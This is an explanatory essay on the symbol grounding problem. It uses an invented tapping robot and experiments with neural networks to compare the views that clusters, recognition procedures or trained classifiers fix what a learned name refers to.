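# How artificial agents can ground symbols in learned perceptual categories

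## The symbol grounding problem and the terms of the question

Symbol grounding is the task of connecting a symbol to what it stands for without relying on an outside interpreter. A symbol is a token, such as the word "horse" or the numeral "2", that a system can store, combine with other tokens and use in rules. Its shape is arbitrary and need not resemble what it stands for. People supply the meaning when they read such tokens, but a computer that manipulates them has no reader inside it, so it is hard to see how its symbols could be about anything except through the people who use it.

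One approach to the problem is to give a machine sensors and let it learn to sort their readings into groups and attach a name to each group. Engineers know how to build such systems. It is harder to say what each name stands for, and philosophers and AI researchers have given several incompatible answers.

### Harnad's dictionary and his way out of it

The best-known statement of the problem is Stevan Harnad's 1990 paper *The Symbol Grounding Problem*. Harnad, a cognitive scientist, asked readers to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in other Chinese words. Someone who looks up the word for zebra finds the characters for horse and stripes, looks those up, and finds more characters. An adult who already speaks another language might eventually work out what the words mean by drawing on that language and on experience of the world, much as cryptologists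 decipher ancient scripts. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from the dictionary alone never would. Harnad thought that a purely symbolic model of the mind is in the same position as this second learner.

Harnad's reason comes from his definition of a symbol system. Such a system has arbitrary physical tokens, simple and compound, and explicit rules for combining them. The rules are themselves strings of tokens, and they operate only on the tokens' shapes. It must also be possible to interpret the whole system systematically, as we interpret a calculator's numerals as numbers, but a person has to do the interpreting. Harnad borrowed an argument from the philosopher John Searle, who imagined carrying out by hand every step of a program that converses in perfect Chinese. Searle knows no Chinese and would understand none of the conversation, so he argued that a computer running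 the program would not understand it either.

The usual reply was that the symbols get their meaning once someone connects the system to the world in the right way, for example by adding a camera. Harnad answered that this takes the hard part for granted, because a camera delivers images and something still has to pick out the horses in them. He proposed building symbols from the bottom up, out of three kinds of representation.

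An *iconic representation* is an internal analogue copy of the pattern that an object projects onto the senses, such as the shape of a horse on the retina. A system can discriminate between two inputs by comparing their icons to judge whether the inputs are the same or different, and how alike they are. It can do this without knowing what either input is. According to Harnad, icons are no use for naming things because there are too many of them and they blend into one another.

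A *categorical representation* is an icon filtered to keep only the features that reliably separate members of a category from the things a system might confuse with them. It lets the system identify inputs, which means giving the same name to a whole class of them. Harnad supposed that a system must learn most of these filters from experience, and he suggested using a neural network to learn them. The network would receive icons along with feedback about their names and adjust its weights until it stopped confusing them.

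A *symbolic representation* is a string of names that describes membership in a category. Harnad's example is "zebra" = "horse" & "stripes". Someone who has learned to identify horses and stripes but has never seen a zebra could use this string to recognise one at first sight, so "zebra" inherits its grounding from the two simpler names. Harnad wrote that names amount to "an inert taxonomy" until a system can combine them into propositions in this way.

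*The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 2003), an encyclopedia entry with the same title as the earlier paper, describes grounding more briefly as the capacity to pick out the things one's symbols refer to. Harnad thought this capacity was necessary for meaning but would not say it was enough, since a robot might have it without being conscious of anything. A separate and simpler question is what a robot's names for the things it senses refer to, and this arises whether or not the robot is conscious.

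### A robot that taps things

An invented example illustrates the plainer worry. A robot taps objects with a small hammer. For each tap, it records the ring's pitch in kilohertz and its decay time, the number of seconds the ring takes to fade. Nobody tells the robot what the objects are.

| Object | Pitch (kHz) | Decay time (s) | Material (the robot cannot sense this) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.1 | 0.9 | metal |
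| B | 2.0 | 1.0 | metal |
| C | 2.2 | 1.1 | metal |
| D | 0.6 | 0.2 | not metal |
| E | 0.5 | 0.1 | not metal |
| F | 0.7 | 0.3 | not metal |

A graph with pitch on one axis and decay time on the other is a small *feature space*, a space in which each object is a point whose coordinates are its measured or learned features. A, B and C lie around (2.1, 1.0), while D, E and F lie around (0.6, 0.2). If one kilohertz and one second count as equal distances, points in the same group are at most 0.29 apart, and points in different groups are at least 1.48 apart. A clustering algorithm, a program that looks for such gaps, would easily find the two groups. The robot stores an arbitrary token, "K1", for the group that contains A, B and C.

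Unlike the network in Harnad's sketch, which learns from feedback about names, the robot finds its group first and names it afterwards, with no teacher.

Similar experiments with real robots have given messier results. In *Robotic Perception of Material* (Krotkov, Klatzky and Zumel, 1995), a robot hit objects to tell their materials apart by sound. It relied on the angle of internal friction, which in theory depends on an object's material and not on its shape. In the experiments, the angle varied with the frequency of the sound, so it was a less consistent sign of the material than the theory predicted.

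Sinapov and Stoytchev (2009), in *From Acoustic Object Recognition to Object Categorization by a Humanoid Robot*, came closer to the invented case. Their robot grasped, shook, dropped, pushed and tapped 36 household objects, ten times each, which gave 1,800 recordings. It learned to recognise individual objects by sound and then grouped the ones it tended to confuse, such as a rubber ball and a tennis ball. The grouping did not use the material labels that the researchers had given every object. Many of the nine resulting groups contained either objects of the same material or objects with something inside them. Material and contents are different properties, and nothing in the recordings indicated which of the two a given group reflected.

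### Five things that K1 might be tied to

In the invented case, K1 is connected in some way to at least five things, and it is easy to switch between them without noticing.

A *cluster* is a group of points in feature space that lie close together and apart from other groups. K1's cluster consists of three pairs of numbers, and it contains object A's reading rather than object A itself. If the robot taps a fourth metal object and gets (1.9, 0.8), the cluster gains a point.

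Three points alone do not determine whether a fourth belongs with them, so the robot needs a *detector*, the learned mechanism that decides whether a new input belongs to a category. The same cluster is compatible with many detectors. A simple one might measure a new reading's distance from the centre of each group and accept it as K1 if the K1 centre, (2.1, 1.0), is nearer. Another might ignore decay time and accept any pitch above 1.4 kHz. Both sort the six objects correctly but give different results for some other readings, such as (1.5, 0.1), a fairly high note that fades at once. The pitch detector accepts this reading, but the distance detector rejects it because it lies 1.08 from the K1 centre and only 0.91 from the other.

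The detector is the last stage of the *recognition procedure*, the whole series of steps, including sensing, by which an agent decides whether a name applies. Here the robot strikes the object, records the sound, extracts the two numbers and runs the detector on them. A second robot with an identical detector would follow a different procedure if it used a felt mallet or gripped each object while striking it, and it could get different numbers from the same spoon.

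The *extension* of a name is the set of things the name is true of (Quine, 1951, *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*). Its members are objects in the world, such as pans and keys, and can include objects the robot never taps. Which objects belong to the extension of K1 depends on what K1 stands for. A glass bowl that rings at 2.1 kHz for one second is in the extension if K1 is true of anything that rings that way, but not if K1 is true only of metal things.

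The last term is the *property* of being metal. A property is a way things are, whether or not anyone detects it. A, B and C were metal before the robot existed. Orilia and Paolini Paoletti (2025), in *Properties*, also describe properties as what people attribute to things when they say, for instance, that a leaf is green. A property differs from the set of things that have it. When a mint strikes a new metal coin, the set of metal coins grows, but the property of being metal doesn't change.

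A change to the equipment can alter one of these things and leave others the same. Suppose an engineer fits a new microphone that reads every pitch 0.9 kHz too low. When the robot taps object A again, it records 1.2 kHz instead of 2.1 kHz. Its recognition procedure has changed, since the microphone is part of it. The detector has not changed, but if it is the one that accepts any pitch above 1.4 kHz, it now rejects A. The old cluster is still in memory, and A is still metal. A is no longer a K1 if the name means whatever the detector currently accepts, but if the name means metal, A is still a K1 and the robot has made a mistake.

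### Reference, and why extension is not enough

*Reference* is the relation between a name and what it stands for or, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) describes it, between representational tokens and objects or properties. The standard example is a proper name, such as "Barack Obama", which refers to Barack Obama. K1 is less straightforward because it is a general name, one that can be true of many things. Quine held that a general term does not purport to name an entity but is true of each of many things, of one, or of none. Other philosophers count words for kinds and properties as referring terms too, in which case K1 might refer to the property of being metal, much as "Obama" refers to a man.

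A list of everything K1 is true of does not settle what K1 means, as a well-known example from Quine shows. If every creature with a heart has a kidney, and every creature with a kidney has a heart, then the phrases "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" have the same extension, yet they differ in meaning. Similarly, the names "Morning Star" and "Evening Star" both refer to Venus, but astronomers had to discover this by observation, and nobody could have worked it out by reflecting on the two names.

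The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) gives a version of this argument that uses claims about belief, which is firmer than appealing to a vague feeling that some sentences are more informative than others. John may believe that all creatures with hearts are creatures with hearts but have no opinion about their kidneys. The sentence "John believes that all creatures with hearts are creatures with hearts" is then true, but it becomes false if "kidneys" replaces the second "hearts". The phrases "creatures with hearts" and "creatures with kidneys" have the same extension, so the difference must come from something else in their meaning.

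The robot can get into the same situation if it is given a magnet and a second name, M1, for objects that stick to the magnet. If iron is the only metal in its workshop and nothing else there rings as iron does, K1 and M1 are true of exactly the same objects within the workshop. The robot can still apply K1 to an object before testing it with the magnet, and it has to discover that every K1 is an M1, whereas it does not have to discover that every K1 is a K1. The two names would also stop applying to the same objects if someone brought in a brass bell, which rings but does not stick to a magnet.

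The original six taps also do not determine what K1 means. "Is metal", "rings above 1.4 kHz" and "rings for more than half a second" are each true of A, B and C and false of D, E and F, so K1 could mean any of the three based on those objects alone.

### What K1 stands for, and what makes it so

Someone who asks about the meaning of K1 may want to know what it means or why it means that. The philosopher David Lewis separated these questions in 1970, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes with approval. The first task is to describe which symbols go with which aspects of the world, and the second is to say what facts about a person or a population make those pairings the ones in force. "Only confusion comes of mixing these two topics", Lewis wrote. The encyclopedia gives the analogy of an anthropologist who can describe a community's table manners in full detail without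 asking how the community came to have those manners rather than others. Philosophers call a theory that assigns meanings *semantic*, and a theory about what gives symbols those meanings *metasemantic*.

The claim that K1 stands for metal is a semantic one. A metasemantic claim would explain why it does. K1 might stand for metal because metal caused the readings that led the robot to coin the name, or because the engineers meant it to. Two people can also agree on what fixes the meaning, such as the robot's history of tapping, and still disagree about whether that history ties K1 to metal or to a kind of sound.

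In his 2003 entry, Harnad left room for more than one view of meaning. He noted a suggestion that a word's meaning is the rule for picking out what it refers to, which would put K1's meaning inside the robot. He added that "meaning" can also be used more widely, to cover both the means of picking things out and the things themselves. K1's meaning would then include some of the objects on the bench.

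On one of the rival views, the learned cluster is enough to ground the name. On another, the name means the procedure for applying it. On a third, which descends from the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, the name refers to a hidden property that explains the readings. On a fourth, it refers to whatever agents with different sensors and histories could share. Defenders of each view have to explain what K1 stands for, and what about the robot, its makers or its surroundings makes K1 stand for that rather than something else.

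## The view that a learned cluster is enough to ground a name

One answer to the question about K1 is that the robot has already done everything grounding requires. It sorted its readings into two groups without a teacher, attached a token to one of them, and can now decide whether the token applies to the next object it taps. None of this involves an outside reader. On this view, finding the groups is the hard part, and naming them is easy.

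The mathematician James Franklin (1996), in *How a neural net grows symbols*, made an ambitious case for this view. He wanted to combine rule-based programs with neural networks. People can read, add and delete the rules in a rule-based program, but such programs handle raw data, such as pictures of faces, poorly. Neural networks learn easily from raw data, but their builders struggle to tell what each part does or to reuse a part for another job. A rule of the form "if X then Y" could be added on top of a network if something connected X to the network's data.

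### Why grounding might have to be clustering

Franklin thought this engineering problem had the same core as Harnad's problem of how the word "cat" becomes connected to cats, and as the problem of data reduction, which the brain solves all the time. Each retina has over 100 million receptors that respond many times a second, and from their signals the brain picks out a small number of lasting things. According to Franklin, all three problems call for a principled way to turn a large continuous space of experience into a set of discrete items while losing as little information as possible.

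Franklin then defined cluster analysis by what an algorithm achieves, whatever its method. The algorithm must take unlabelled data, with some measure of how similar two points are, and sort the points into groups whose members resemble each other more than they resemble members of other groups. Normally it should also divide up the space around the points so that it can place new ones. This definition is broad enough that Franklin could conclude that any solution to the three problems must be a form of cluster analysis, even if its inventor calls it something else.

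Discrete items matter because a system can recombine them. Franklin compared a trained neural network to a thermometer. A thermometer's reading follows the temperature and can be wrong, but it cannot represent any temperature except the present one. According to Franklin, people can plan, remember and make things up because they divide experience into items that they can take apart and recombine, as when someone imagines a golden mountain. This partly answers Harnad's complaint that names are inert until a system can combine them.

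Clusters can also contain smaller clusters, and Franklin used this to explain statements of the form "a cat is a kind of animal". The cluster of cats is a subset of the cluster of animals, so an algorithm that finds both has also found the relation between them. Suppose the robot taps many more metal objects and finds that the K1 readings form two tighter groups, which it names K2 and K3. The clustering already shows that every K2 is a K1, so the robot does not need an experiment like the one it ran to learn that every K1 sticks to a magnet. Some critics had claimed that neural networks could not produce such structures, and Franklin answered that hierarchical clustering extracts a tree from continuous data.

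In the robot example, an engineer puts a single object under the hammer each time, so the robot doesn't have to divide its experience into objects. Franklin thought that this division was an earlier grounding problem, and that clustering could handle it too. A pixel in a picture is a point with two coordinates for position and one for colour. The pixels of a black spot on a white page lie close together in this space and far from the white ones, so a clustering algorithm can pick out the spot as one thing. Adding a coordinate for time might let the algorithm connect a ball that rolls behind a chair with the ball that comes out on the other side.

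The step from discrete items to clusters is doubtful, because a system can divide a continuous range that has no gaps. The law divides people into minors and adults at a birthday, although ages do not bunch on either side of it. Franklin could answer that people define "adult" with words they already have, such as "year", so the name needs no cluster of its own. That answer works less well for "tall" or "warm", which children learn largely from examples even though heights and temperatures vary smoothly. His argument is more convincing for names like "cat", where experience falls into well-separated groups.

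### The calculation

The robot's six readings are easy to cluster. A common algorithm, k-means, starts with a chosen number of centres, here two. It assigns each reading to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the mean of its group, and repeats these steps until the groups stop changing.

Suppose the robot starts with a poor choice of centres, the readings of A and C, which are both metal. On the first pass, C is grouped alone and the other five objects are grouped with A. The mean of those five is (1.18, 0.5). A and B are now about 1.0 from that mean but 0.22 from C, so on the second pass they join C. The centres move to (2.1, 1.0) and (0.6, 0.2), and a third pass changes nothing.

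The robot then taps a new object and records a pitch of 1.8 kHz and a decay time of 0.8 seconds. It works out the distance to each centre:

- from the K1 centre, √(0.3² + 0.2²) = √0.13, or about 0.36
- from the other centre, √(1.2² + 0.6²) = √1.80, or about 1.34

The first centre is nearer, so the robot calls the object K1. It can now use the name in a rule, such as one that sends every K1 to the left-hand bin, and follow that rule without a person interpreting the token.

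### Leader clustering and adaptive resonance

In this form, k-means requires all the readings at once and the number of groups in advance. A working robot meets objects one at a time and may not know how many kinds there are, so *leader clustering* suits it better. The designer sets a radius, and the first reading becomes the leader of the first group. Each later reading joins the group of the nearest leader within the radius, or becomes a new leader if there is none. Arnold, who wrote a program for the algorithm, noted that it typically gives reasonable clusters after a single pass through the data, but that a very small radius produces a very large number of clusters.

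Franklin pointed out that this speed has a drawback, because the result can depend on the order in which the data arrive. Order does not affect the six original objects, whose groups are so far apart that any radius from 0.3 to 1.4 gives the same two groups. It can matter when a seventh object lies between them. Suppose the radius is 1.1 and the seventh object, H, rings at 1.3 kHz for 0.5 seconds. If the robot taps H last, A and D are already leaders, and H joins D, which is 0.76 away. If it taps H first, H becomes a leader, and the other six all join it because they lie within 1.1 of it (the farthest, C, is 1.08 away). The robot then has one group of seven objects and no separate name for the ones that ring.

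A family of neural networks works in much the same way. Their designers drew on adaptive resonance theory, which holds that learning often depends on feedback loops in the brain's circuits. Each category in such a network has a stored template. The network compares an input with a template and tests whether the match is close enough for the category to learn from the input. If no existing category passes, the network can start a new one. *Distributed dual vigilance fuzzy adaptive resonance theory learns online, retrieves arbitrarily-shaped clusters* (2019) describes the outcome as a division of the data space into clusters. The strictness of the test, which engineers call vigilance, controls how large the categories grow, as the radius does in leader clustering.

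Franklin accepted the view that ART1, an early network of this kind, is a leader algorithm whose leaders adapt to the data. He mentioned that relatives of ART1 had successfully classified fingerprint images and Chinese characters. Engineers have also made the results depend less on the order of the inputs. *An improved neural network leader algorithm* describes a modified ART1 that groups factory parts with the machines that process them. Its designers shuffled three data sets, including one with 1,000 parts and 100 types of machine, and the groupings remained stable. The 2019 network was also designed partly to reduce order dependence.

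Where the clusters still depend on the order in which a robot meets objects, two identical robots could tap the same seven objects and end up with different sets of names. Someone who thinks that clusters ground names can accept this, because people who meet things in a different order may also divide them up differently, and we don't conclude that their words are meaningless. But the name then gets its content from the robot's history as well as from the objects.

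### Teaching networks new names by description

Even if clusters ground some names, a robot could not form a separate cluster for every word it might need. Harnad expected descriptions to ground the rest, as in his zebra example. Between 1998 and 2004, Harnad, Angelo Cangelosi, Alberto Greco and others tested this idea on neural networks that were small even for the time.

Greco, Cangelosi and Harnad first reported this work in 1998, in *A connectionist model for categorical perception and symbol grounding*. Cangelosi, Greco and Harnad published a fuller version with a second experiment in 2000, in *From Robotic Toil to Symbolic Theft*. The researchers used ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Each had 49 input units that served as a simple retina, six more for names, and a hidden layer of just five units. The training images were 256 circles, ellipses, squares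 and rectangles of varying size and position.

Training had three stages. The networks first learned to sort the images by producing, for each one, the largest example of its shape, over 10,000 passes through the whole set. They then spent 2,000 passes learning to give the shape's name as well. In the last stage, which took 1,000 passes, the researchers presented only pairs of names, such as "circle" with "symmetric" and "ellipse" with "asymmetric", and trained the networks to reproduce both. They then tested whether a network shown a circle would produce "symmetric", a name that had never been paired with an image during training.

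In the second experiment, the networks learned to name horses, turtles, stripes and spots, and then learned from names alone that a zebra is a horse with stripes and a "sportoise" is a turtle with spots. Control networks in both experiments skipped the stage that taught the basic names.

| Correct answers to images | Networks taught the basic names | Control networks |
|---|---|---|
| Circle, ellipse, square, rectangle | 97% | 15% |
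| Symmetric, asymmetric | 92% | 63% |
| Zebra, sportoise | 83% | 7% |

The result for "symmetric" is weaker than it looks, because the control networks had not learned the basic names and still beat the 50% expected from guessing between two names. Cangelosi and colleagues traced this to the sorting stage, which had already placed circles near squares and ellipses near rectangles in the network's internal space. For example, the distance between circles and squares was 0.82, against 1.42 between ellipses and squares. They called "symmetric" a partly "prepared" category because sorting had partly formed the grouping before the descriptions named it.

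The zebra experiment avoids some of this trouble, but its control figure is puzzling. Cangelosi and colleagues reported that the controls gave 7% correct answers overall, but their network-by-network results show the controls naming the zebra correctly 61% of the time on average and the sportoise 10%. Several control networks answering "zebra" to almost anything could produce this pattern. The number of networks that reached 50% on both names is a safer guide than the percentages. Eight of the ten trained networks did so, and none of the ten controls did.

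The hidden-layer measurements are also relevant to Franklin's view. The average distance between the centres of the four shape categories rose from 0.15 before training to 1.14 after the sorting stage, and only to 1.16 after the networks learned the names. Most of the separation was in place before the networks learned any names, as one would expect if naming is the easy part. But the researchers had given the networks the correct shape for each image, so the networks did not find the groups themselves.

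In 2004, Riga, Cangelosi and Greco removed that help in *Symbol Grounding Transfer with Hybrid Self-Organizing/Supervised Neural Networks*. They replaced the sorting stage with a self-organising map, which arranges inputs on a grid so that similar ones land near each other, without being given correct answers. The images showed squares, crosses and groups of dots in red, green or blue. A second network learned the names of the colours and shapes from the finished map, and then learned new names from descriptions, such as "DAX" for something "red" and "square". When 30 networks saw 27 images of objects they knew only from descriptions, they named 89.7% correctly. Riga and colleagues reported no control networks this time, and they still taught every name. Even so, the result suggests that groups a network finds unaided can support names it later learns by description.

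Learning from descriptions also saves effort. Cangelosi, Greco and Harnad (2002) illustrated this in *Symbol Grounding and the Symbolic Theft Hypothesis* with simulated creatures that gather mushrooms. All the creatures learned by trial and error which mushrooms to eat and which to mark. They then had to learn to return to mushrooms that should be both eaten and marked. Some learned this from the features of the mushrooms and others only from hearing the calls "eat" and "mark". The listeners correctly returned to 55 mushrooms and the others to 44, and when the two groups competed, the listeners took over the population in fewer than ten generations. The simulation needed creatures that already used the calls correctly, and they had learned this from feedback the programmers supplied.

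### Whether the designer smuggles the meaning in

The best-known objection to this line of work targets that feedback. In 2005 the philosophers Taddeo and Floridi, in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, reviewed eight proposed solutions and rejected them all. They asked each one to satisfy the *zero semantical commitment condition*, which says that an agent must not start out with meanings already installed and that nobody may upload them from outside. The agent may have sensors, algorithms and other resources of its own, as long as they do not already carry meaning.

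The shape networks clearly fail. A researcher who knew what circles were chose the training images and corrected the answers, so Taddeo and Floridi counted the grounding as borrowed from the researcher. They thought networks without a teacher also fail, because a designer builds in their biases and feature detectors and someone must check afterwards whether the groups make sense. Rosenstein and Cohen designed a robot much like the one with the hammer. It recorded its distance from objects at regular intervals and clustered the resulting curves, which fell into types that people would call "chase" or "escape". Taddeo and Floridi similarly objected that the coordinate system in which the robot plotted its data was itself a framework of meaning that the programmer had imposed.

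No training signal shaped K1, but an engineer chose to record pitch and decay time and to count one kilohertz as equal to one second. With these scales, the high note that fades at once, (1.5, 0.1), is not a K1. If the engineer counts differences in pitch double, the note is 1.50 from the K1 centre and 1.80 from the other, so it becomes a K1. An engineer could therefore adjust the scales until the groups matched a category she had in mind.

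A defender of this view can reply that shaping a category is different from supplying its meaning. The engineer might have picked the two measurements because the microphone made them easy to take, without thinking of metal or any other category. The robot would still have found two groups, whether or not anyone checked the result. Animals also inherit senses that register some differences and miss others, and Greco and colleagues expected evolution to have prepared some categories in advance. If an animal's categories are its own despite its inherited senses, it is hard to see why a microphone would stop a robot's categories from being its own. Taddeo and Floridi's condition allows an agent to have sensors and algorithms, but that allowance would cover almost nothing if plotting numbers on two axes already counted as supplying meaning.

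Taddeo and Floridi's own solution gives the defender a further argument. In *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem*, they proposed that an agent's first symbols stand for its own internal states, which its actions bring about. A robot that turns left enters a certain state and attaches a symbol to it, with no goal or trainer involved. Taddeo and Floridi acknowledged that actions and states may vary continuously, but they set aside the details of how the agent divides them into discrete ones. They assumed that agents of the same type would divide them in similar ways, and they counted this as a similarity of hardware that brings in no meaning. Yet Franklin thought any account of grounding had to explain how an agent makes such divisions. If hardware may explain this for their robot, it may also do so for the robot with the hammer.

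Müller (2015) went further in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, arguing that nothing can satisfy the condition, including Taddeo and Floridi's own proposal. If he is right, clustering is no worse in this respect than any other approach. The objection still counts against networks that learn from a teacher's labels, because the teacher's categories determine which answers are correct. Against K1, it shows only that the designer influences which groups the robot finds. Whether those groups match real divisions in the world is a separate question, addressed by theorems about what clustering can achieve.

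A harder problem for the view is that a cluster consists of readings, while names like "cat" are supposed to be true of animals. Franklin asked how "cat" comes to refer to cats and not to dogs, and his answer explains why a system gives all its cat experiences one label. To explain how that label refers to cats, he needs a further claim, perhaps that the label is true of whatever produces experiences in that cluster. If so, the robot makes no mistake when it calls the glass bowl that rings like metal a K1, and anyone who thinks it has misapplied the name must believe that K1 stands for something other than the cluster.

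## The view that a name means the procedure that applies it

The recognition procedure is more directly connected to the objects on the bench than the cluster is. It starts with an object under the hammer and ends with a yes or a no, so linking K1 to the procedure already links it to the objects.

The statement that K1 means the procedure is ambiguous, though. It can express at least four claims:

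- *K1 refers to the procedure.* To call an object K1 is to say that it passes the hammer test, and there is nothing more to being a K1.
- *The procedure is K1's meaning but not its referent.* K1 refers to something else, such as the property of being metal, and the procedure is the robot's way of picking that thing out.
- *The procedure fixes what K1 refers to.* It settles what the name stands for, much as an address settles which house a letter is for.
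- *The procedure is only evidence.* Something else settles what K1 stands for, and the hammer test is one fallible way to find out whether the name applies.

One person can hold several of these at once, which makes them easy to run together.

### Procedural semantics

The computer scientist William Woods introduced the term "procedural semantics" for his way of filling a gap in philosophers' theories of meaning. In *What's in a Link*, Woods (1975) granted that logicians could explain how the truth of a complex sentence depends on the truth of simpler ones, but he thought they had little to offer about the simple ones. They would say that "snow is white" is true in some possible situations and false in others, without explaining how anyone could tell which. Woods thought that anyone who understands the sentence must have stored criteria for deciding, and he proposed that these take the form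 of a procedure that returns "true" or "false".

Woods (2010), in a talk also called *What's in a Link*, recalled that he had come to this idea by puzzling over how a finite head could represent infinitely many possible situations. The only thing he knew of that could do so was something like a computer program.

Woods applied the idea in a system that answered typed questions about the Apollo 11 moon rocks, which he demonstrated at a lunar science conference in 1971. The system turned each question into a short program that went through the items in a class, tested each for a condition, and acted on those that passed, for example by printing them. The same notation could express commands and statements. The tests consulted a database compiled from scientists' work, so the program had no contact with the rocks themselves. Woods pointed out that a designer could replace such a test with one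 that goes to a warehouse and counts the bolts in a bin. This would connect "bolt" to bolts much as the hammer connects K1 to the things on the bench.

Woods held that the procedure is the meaning and that it also determines reference. He defined meaning partly by "abstract procedures for determining reference" and used the example of the Morning Star and the Evening Star to distinguish meaning from reference.

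This account has trouble with sentences that everyone understands but nobody can check, such as "Caesar sneezed as he crossed the Rubicon". Woods conceded that some procedures would return neither "true" nor "false", and that others could not run because they need historical data that nobody has. In those cases, he thought, a system would have to infer how the procedure would behave. Understanding a sentence then means knowing what a check would involve, which is a much weaker requirement than being able to carry one out.

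The psychologists George Miller and Philip Johnson-Laird took a similar approach to everyday words in their 1976 book *Language and Perception*. *Semantics, Conceptual Role* (Block, 1997) counts them and Woods among those who hold that a symbol's meaning includes its role inside a computer or a brain. That role covers both the effects a thought actually has and the effects it would have had if the stimuli had been different.

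The philosopher Patrick Suppes, in *Procedural Semantics*, defended an especially strong form of the claim that the procedure is the meaning. He held that the meaning of "red" is whatever procedure a person uses to apply the word in a given context, and that in its finest detail this meaning is private to that person. His account has the advantage of describing what people do. Suppes (1982), in *Variable-Free Semantics with Remarks on Procedural Extensions*, gave the example of being told that an object in the distance is a cow. The listener works on what reaches his senses, revises the result as he gets closer, and eventually comes to a firm view, without consulting the set of all cows.

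Suppes also wrote out a procedure for "Some balls are green", said about the objects in a room. The procedure checks the objects one at a time, starting from the left. It returns "true" as soon as it finds one that is round and green, and "false" if it runs out of objects. Suppes assumed that being round was an adequate test for being a ball in that room. But if the room contains a green apple and no balls, the procedure still returns "true". Suppes could answer that people have fuller procedures for recognising balls, and that the short one is adequate only where it agrees with those. But it is natural to say that the test is inadequate because an apple is not a ball, and this treats being a ball as something separate from the test.

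### Words as trained classifiers

Woods and his contemporaries wrote their procedures by hand. More recent work replaces them with classifiers, which are detectors trained on labelled examples. The linguist Staffan Larsson proposed in 2013 that part of the meaning of "panda" is whatever allows an agent to classify the pandas around it correctly. *Could the Road to Grounded, Neuro-symbolic AI be Paved with Words-as-Classifiers?* (Kennington and Schlangen, 2025) reproduces his later dictionary entry for "right". Larsson put the classifier and its numerical weights in two fields of the entry and the claim that the object is on the right in a third, which separates the test for applying the word from what a speaker asserts by using it.

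Larsson worked with handmade examples. In *Simple Learning and Compositional Application of Perceptually Grounded Word Meanings*, Kennington and Schlangen (2015) trained a classifier for every word in a collection of spoken descriptions. Each classifier takes an object's features, such as its colour values, position and number of edges, and multiplies each by a learned weight. It then converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1 for how well the word fits. The positive examples for "red" are objects that someone described with the word, and the negative examples are other objects picked at random from the same scenes. Some of the negative examples may be red too, but the method works as long as most are not.

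A classifier for "left of" works the same way, except that its input describes a pair of objects, including the distance between them and which one is further left.

Suppose a table holds, from left to right, a blue block, a red block, a mug and another red block, and someone asks for "the red one left of the mug". The system proceeds as follows:

1. It runs the "red" classifier on all four objects and rescales the scores so that they add up to 1. Say each red block gets 0.45, and the blue block and the mug get 0.05 each.
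2. It does the same with "mug". The mug gets 0.7 and each block gets 0.1.
3. It runs "left of" on every ordered pair of objects. Say a pair scores 0.9 if the first object really is to the left of the second, and 0.1 if not.
4. For each candidate, it multiplies the "left of" score for every possible landmark by that landmark's "mug" score, and adds up the results. For the red block beside the mug, this gives 0.9 × 0.7 for the mug, 0.9 × 0.1 for the other red block and 0.1 × 0.1 for the blue block, or 0.73 in all.
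5. It multiplies this sum by the candidate's "red" score and chooses the object with the highest product.

| Candidate | "Red" | "Left of the mug" | Product | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue block | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.04 | 10% |
| Red block left of the mug | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 79% |
| Mug | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 1% |
| Red block right of the mug | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 10% |

Kennington and Schlangen also rescale the "left of" scores, but this divides every product by the same number, so the ranking doesn't change. The blue block is in the right place and the second red block is the right colour, but only one object scores well on both colour and position. The system never converts the picture into a list of symbols such as RED or BLOCK.

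To test the method, Kennington and Schlangen sat nine people in front of a table with 36 puzzle pieces, and a computer chose a piece for them to describe aloud in German. An experimenter who could not see the choice clicked on the piece she thought they meant. This produced 870 descriptions that led her to the right piece, and 460 of them mentioned another piece as a landmark. The vision software recognised about 32 pieces per scene, so guessing would succeed about 3% of the time. On the landmark descriptions, the system's accuracy was 42% without classifiers for the relation words and 55% with them. It rose to 65% when the landmark descriptions also helped to train the classifiers for the other words. These are good results for so little data, especially as the speech recogniser had a word error rate of 65%.

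Kennington and Schlangen describe the classifier as roughly a word's *intension*, the part of its meaning that determines what the word is true of in each situation. The extension is the set of scores the classifier gives to the objects in the scene. Like Woods, they treat the procedure as both the word's meaning and what determines what the word refers to.

Success at picking out objects is weaker evidence for this view than it seems. Schlangen, Zarrieß and Kennington (2015), in *Resolving References to Objects in Photographs using the Words-As-Classifiers Model*, applied the method to ordinary photographs. On one collection, the system found the right region 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing and 73% for the best rival system. Accuracy was 60% when the classifiers received only each region's position, size and shape, and 53% when they received only its appearance. A classifier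 for "tree" that relies on where trees usually appear in photographs may help find the right region, but few people would call that the meaning of "tree".

The classifier for "metal" was among those that did best on the photographs. It had learned to predict, from pictures alone, which regions people would use the word for, so it would presumably also apply the word to a plastic tray with a convincing metallic finish.

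Context causes a further difficulty. Roy (2005), in *Grounding words in perception and action*, observed that the colour of red wine might be called purple on a paint chart, so no fixed range of colours fits every use of "red". He described a model by Peter Gärdenfors that starts from standard examples of each colour and maps them onto the colours that wines actually have. Suppes instead counted the context as part of the procedure. Either solution works, but "red" then has a great many procedures, and we still need to explain why they all belong to one word.

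### Two robots with one name

Suppose a second robot uses two electrical contacts instead of a hammer. It presses them against an object and measures how well the object conducts electricity. It has also found two groups in its readings, and it happens to use the same token, K1, for the group of objects that conduct well. Both robots test the objects in the same box.

| Object | Tapping robot | Conductivity robot | Material |
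|---|---|---|---|
| Steel spoon | K1 | K1 | metal |
| Glass bowl | K1 | not K1 | not metal |
| Lead weight | not K1 | K1 | metal |
| Graphite stick | not K1 | K1 | not metal |

If K1 refers to the procedure, the robots never disagree, though they seem to disagree about everything except the spoon. The tapping robot reports that the bowl passes the hammer test, the other robot reports that the bowl fails the conductivity test, and both reports are true. A robot that carries out its own procedure correctly cannot be wrong about an object.

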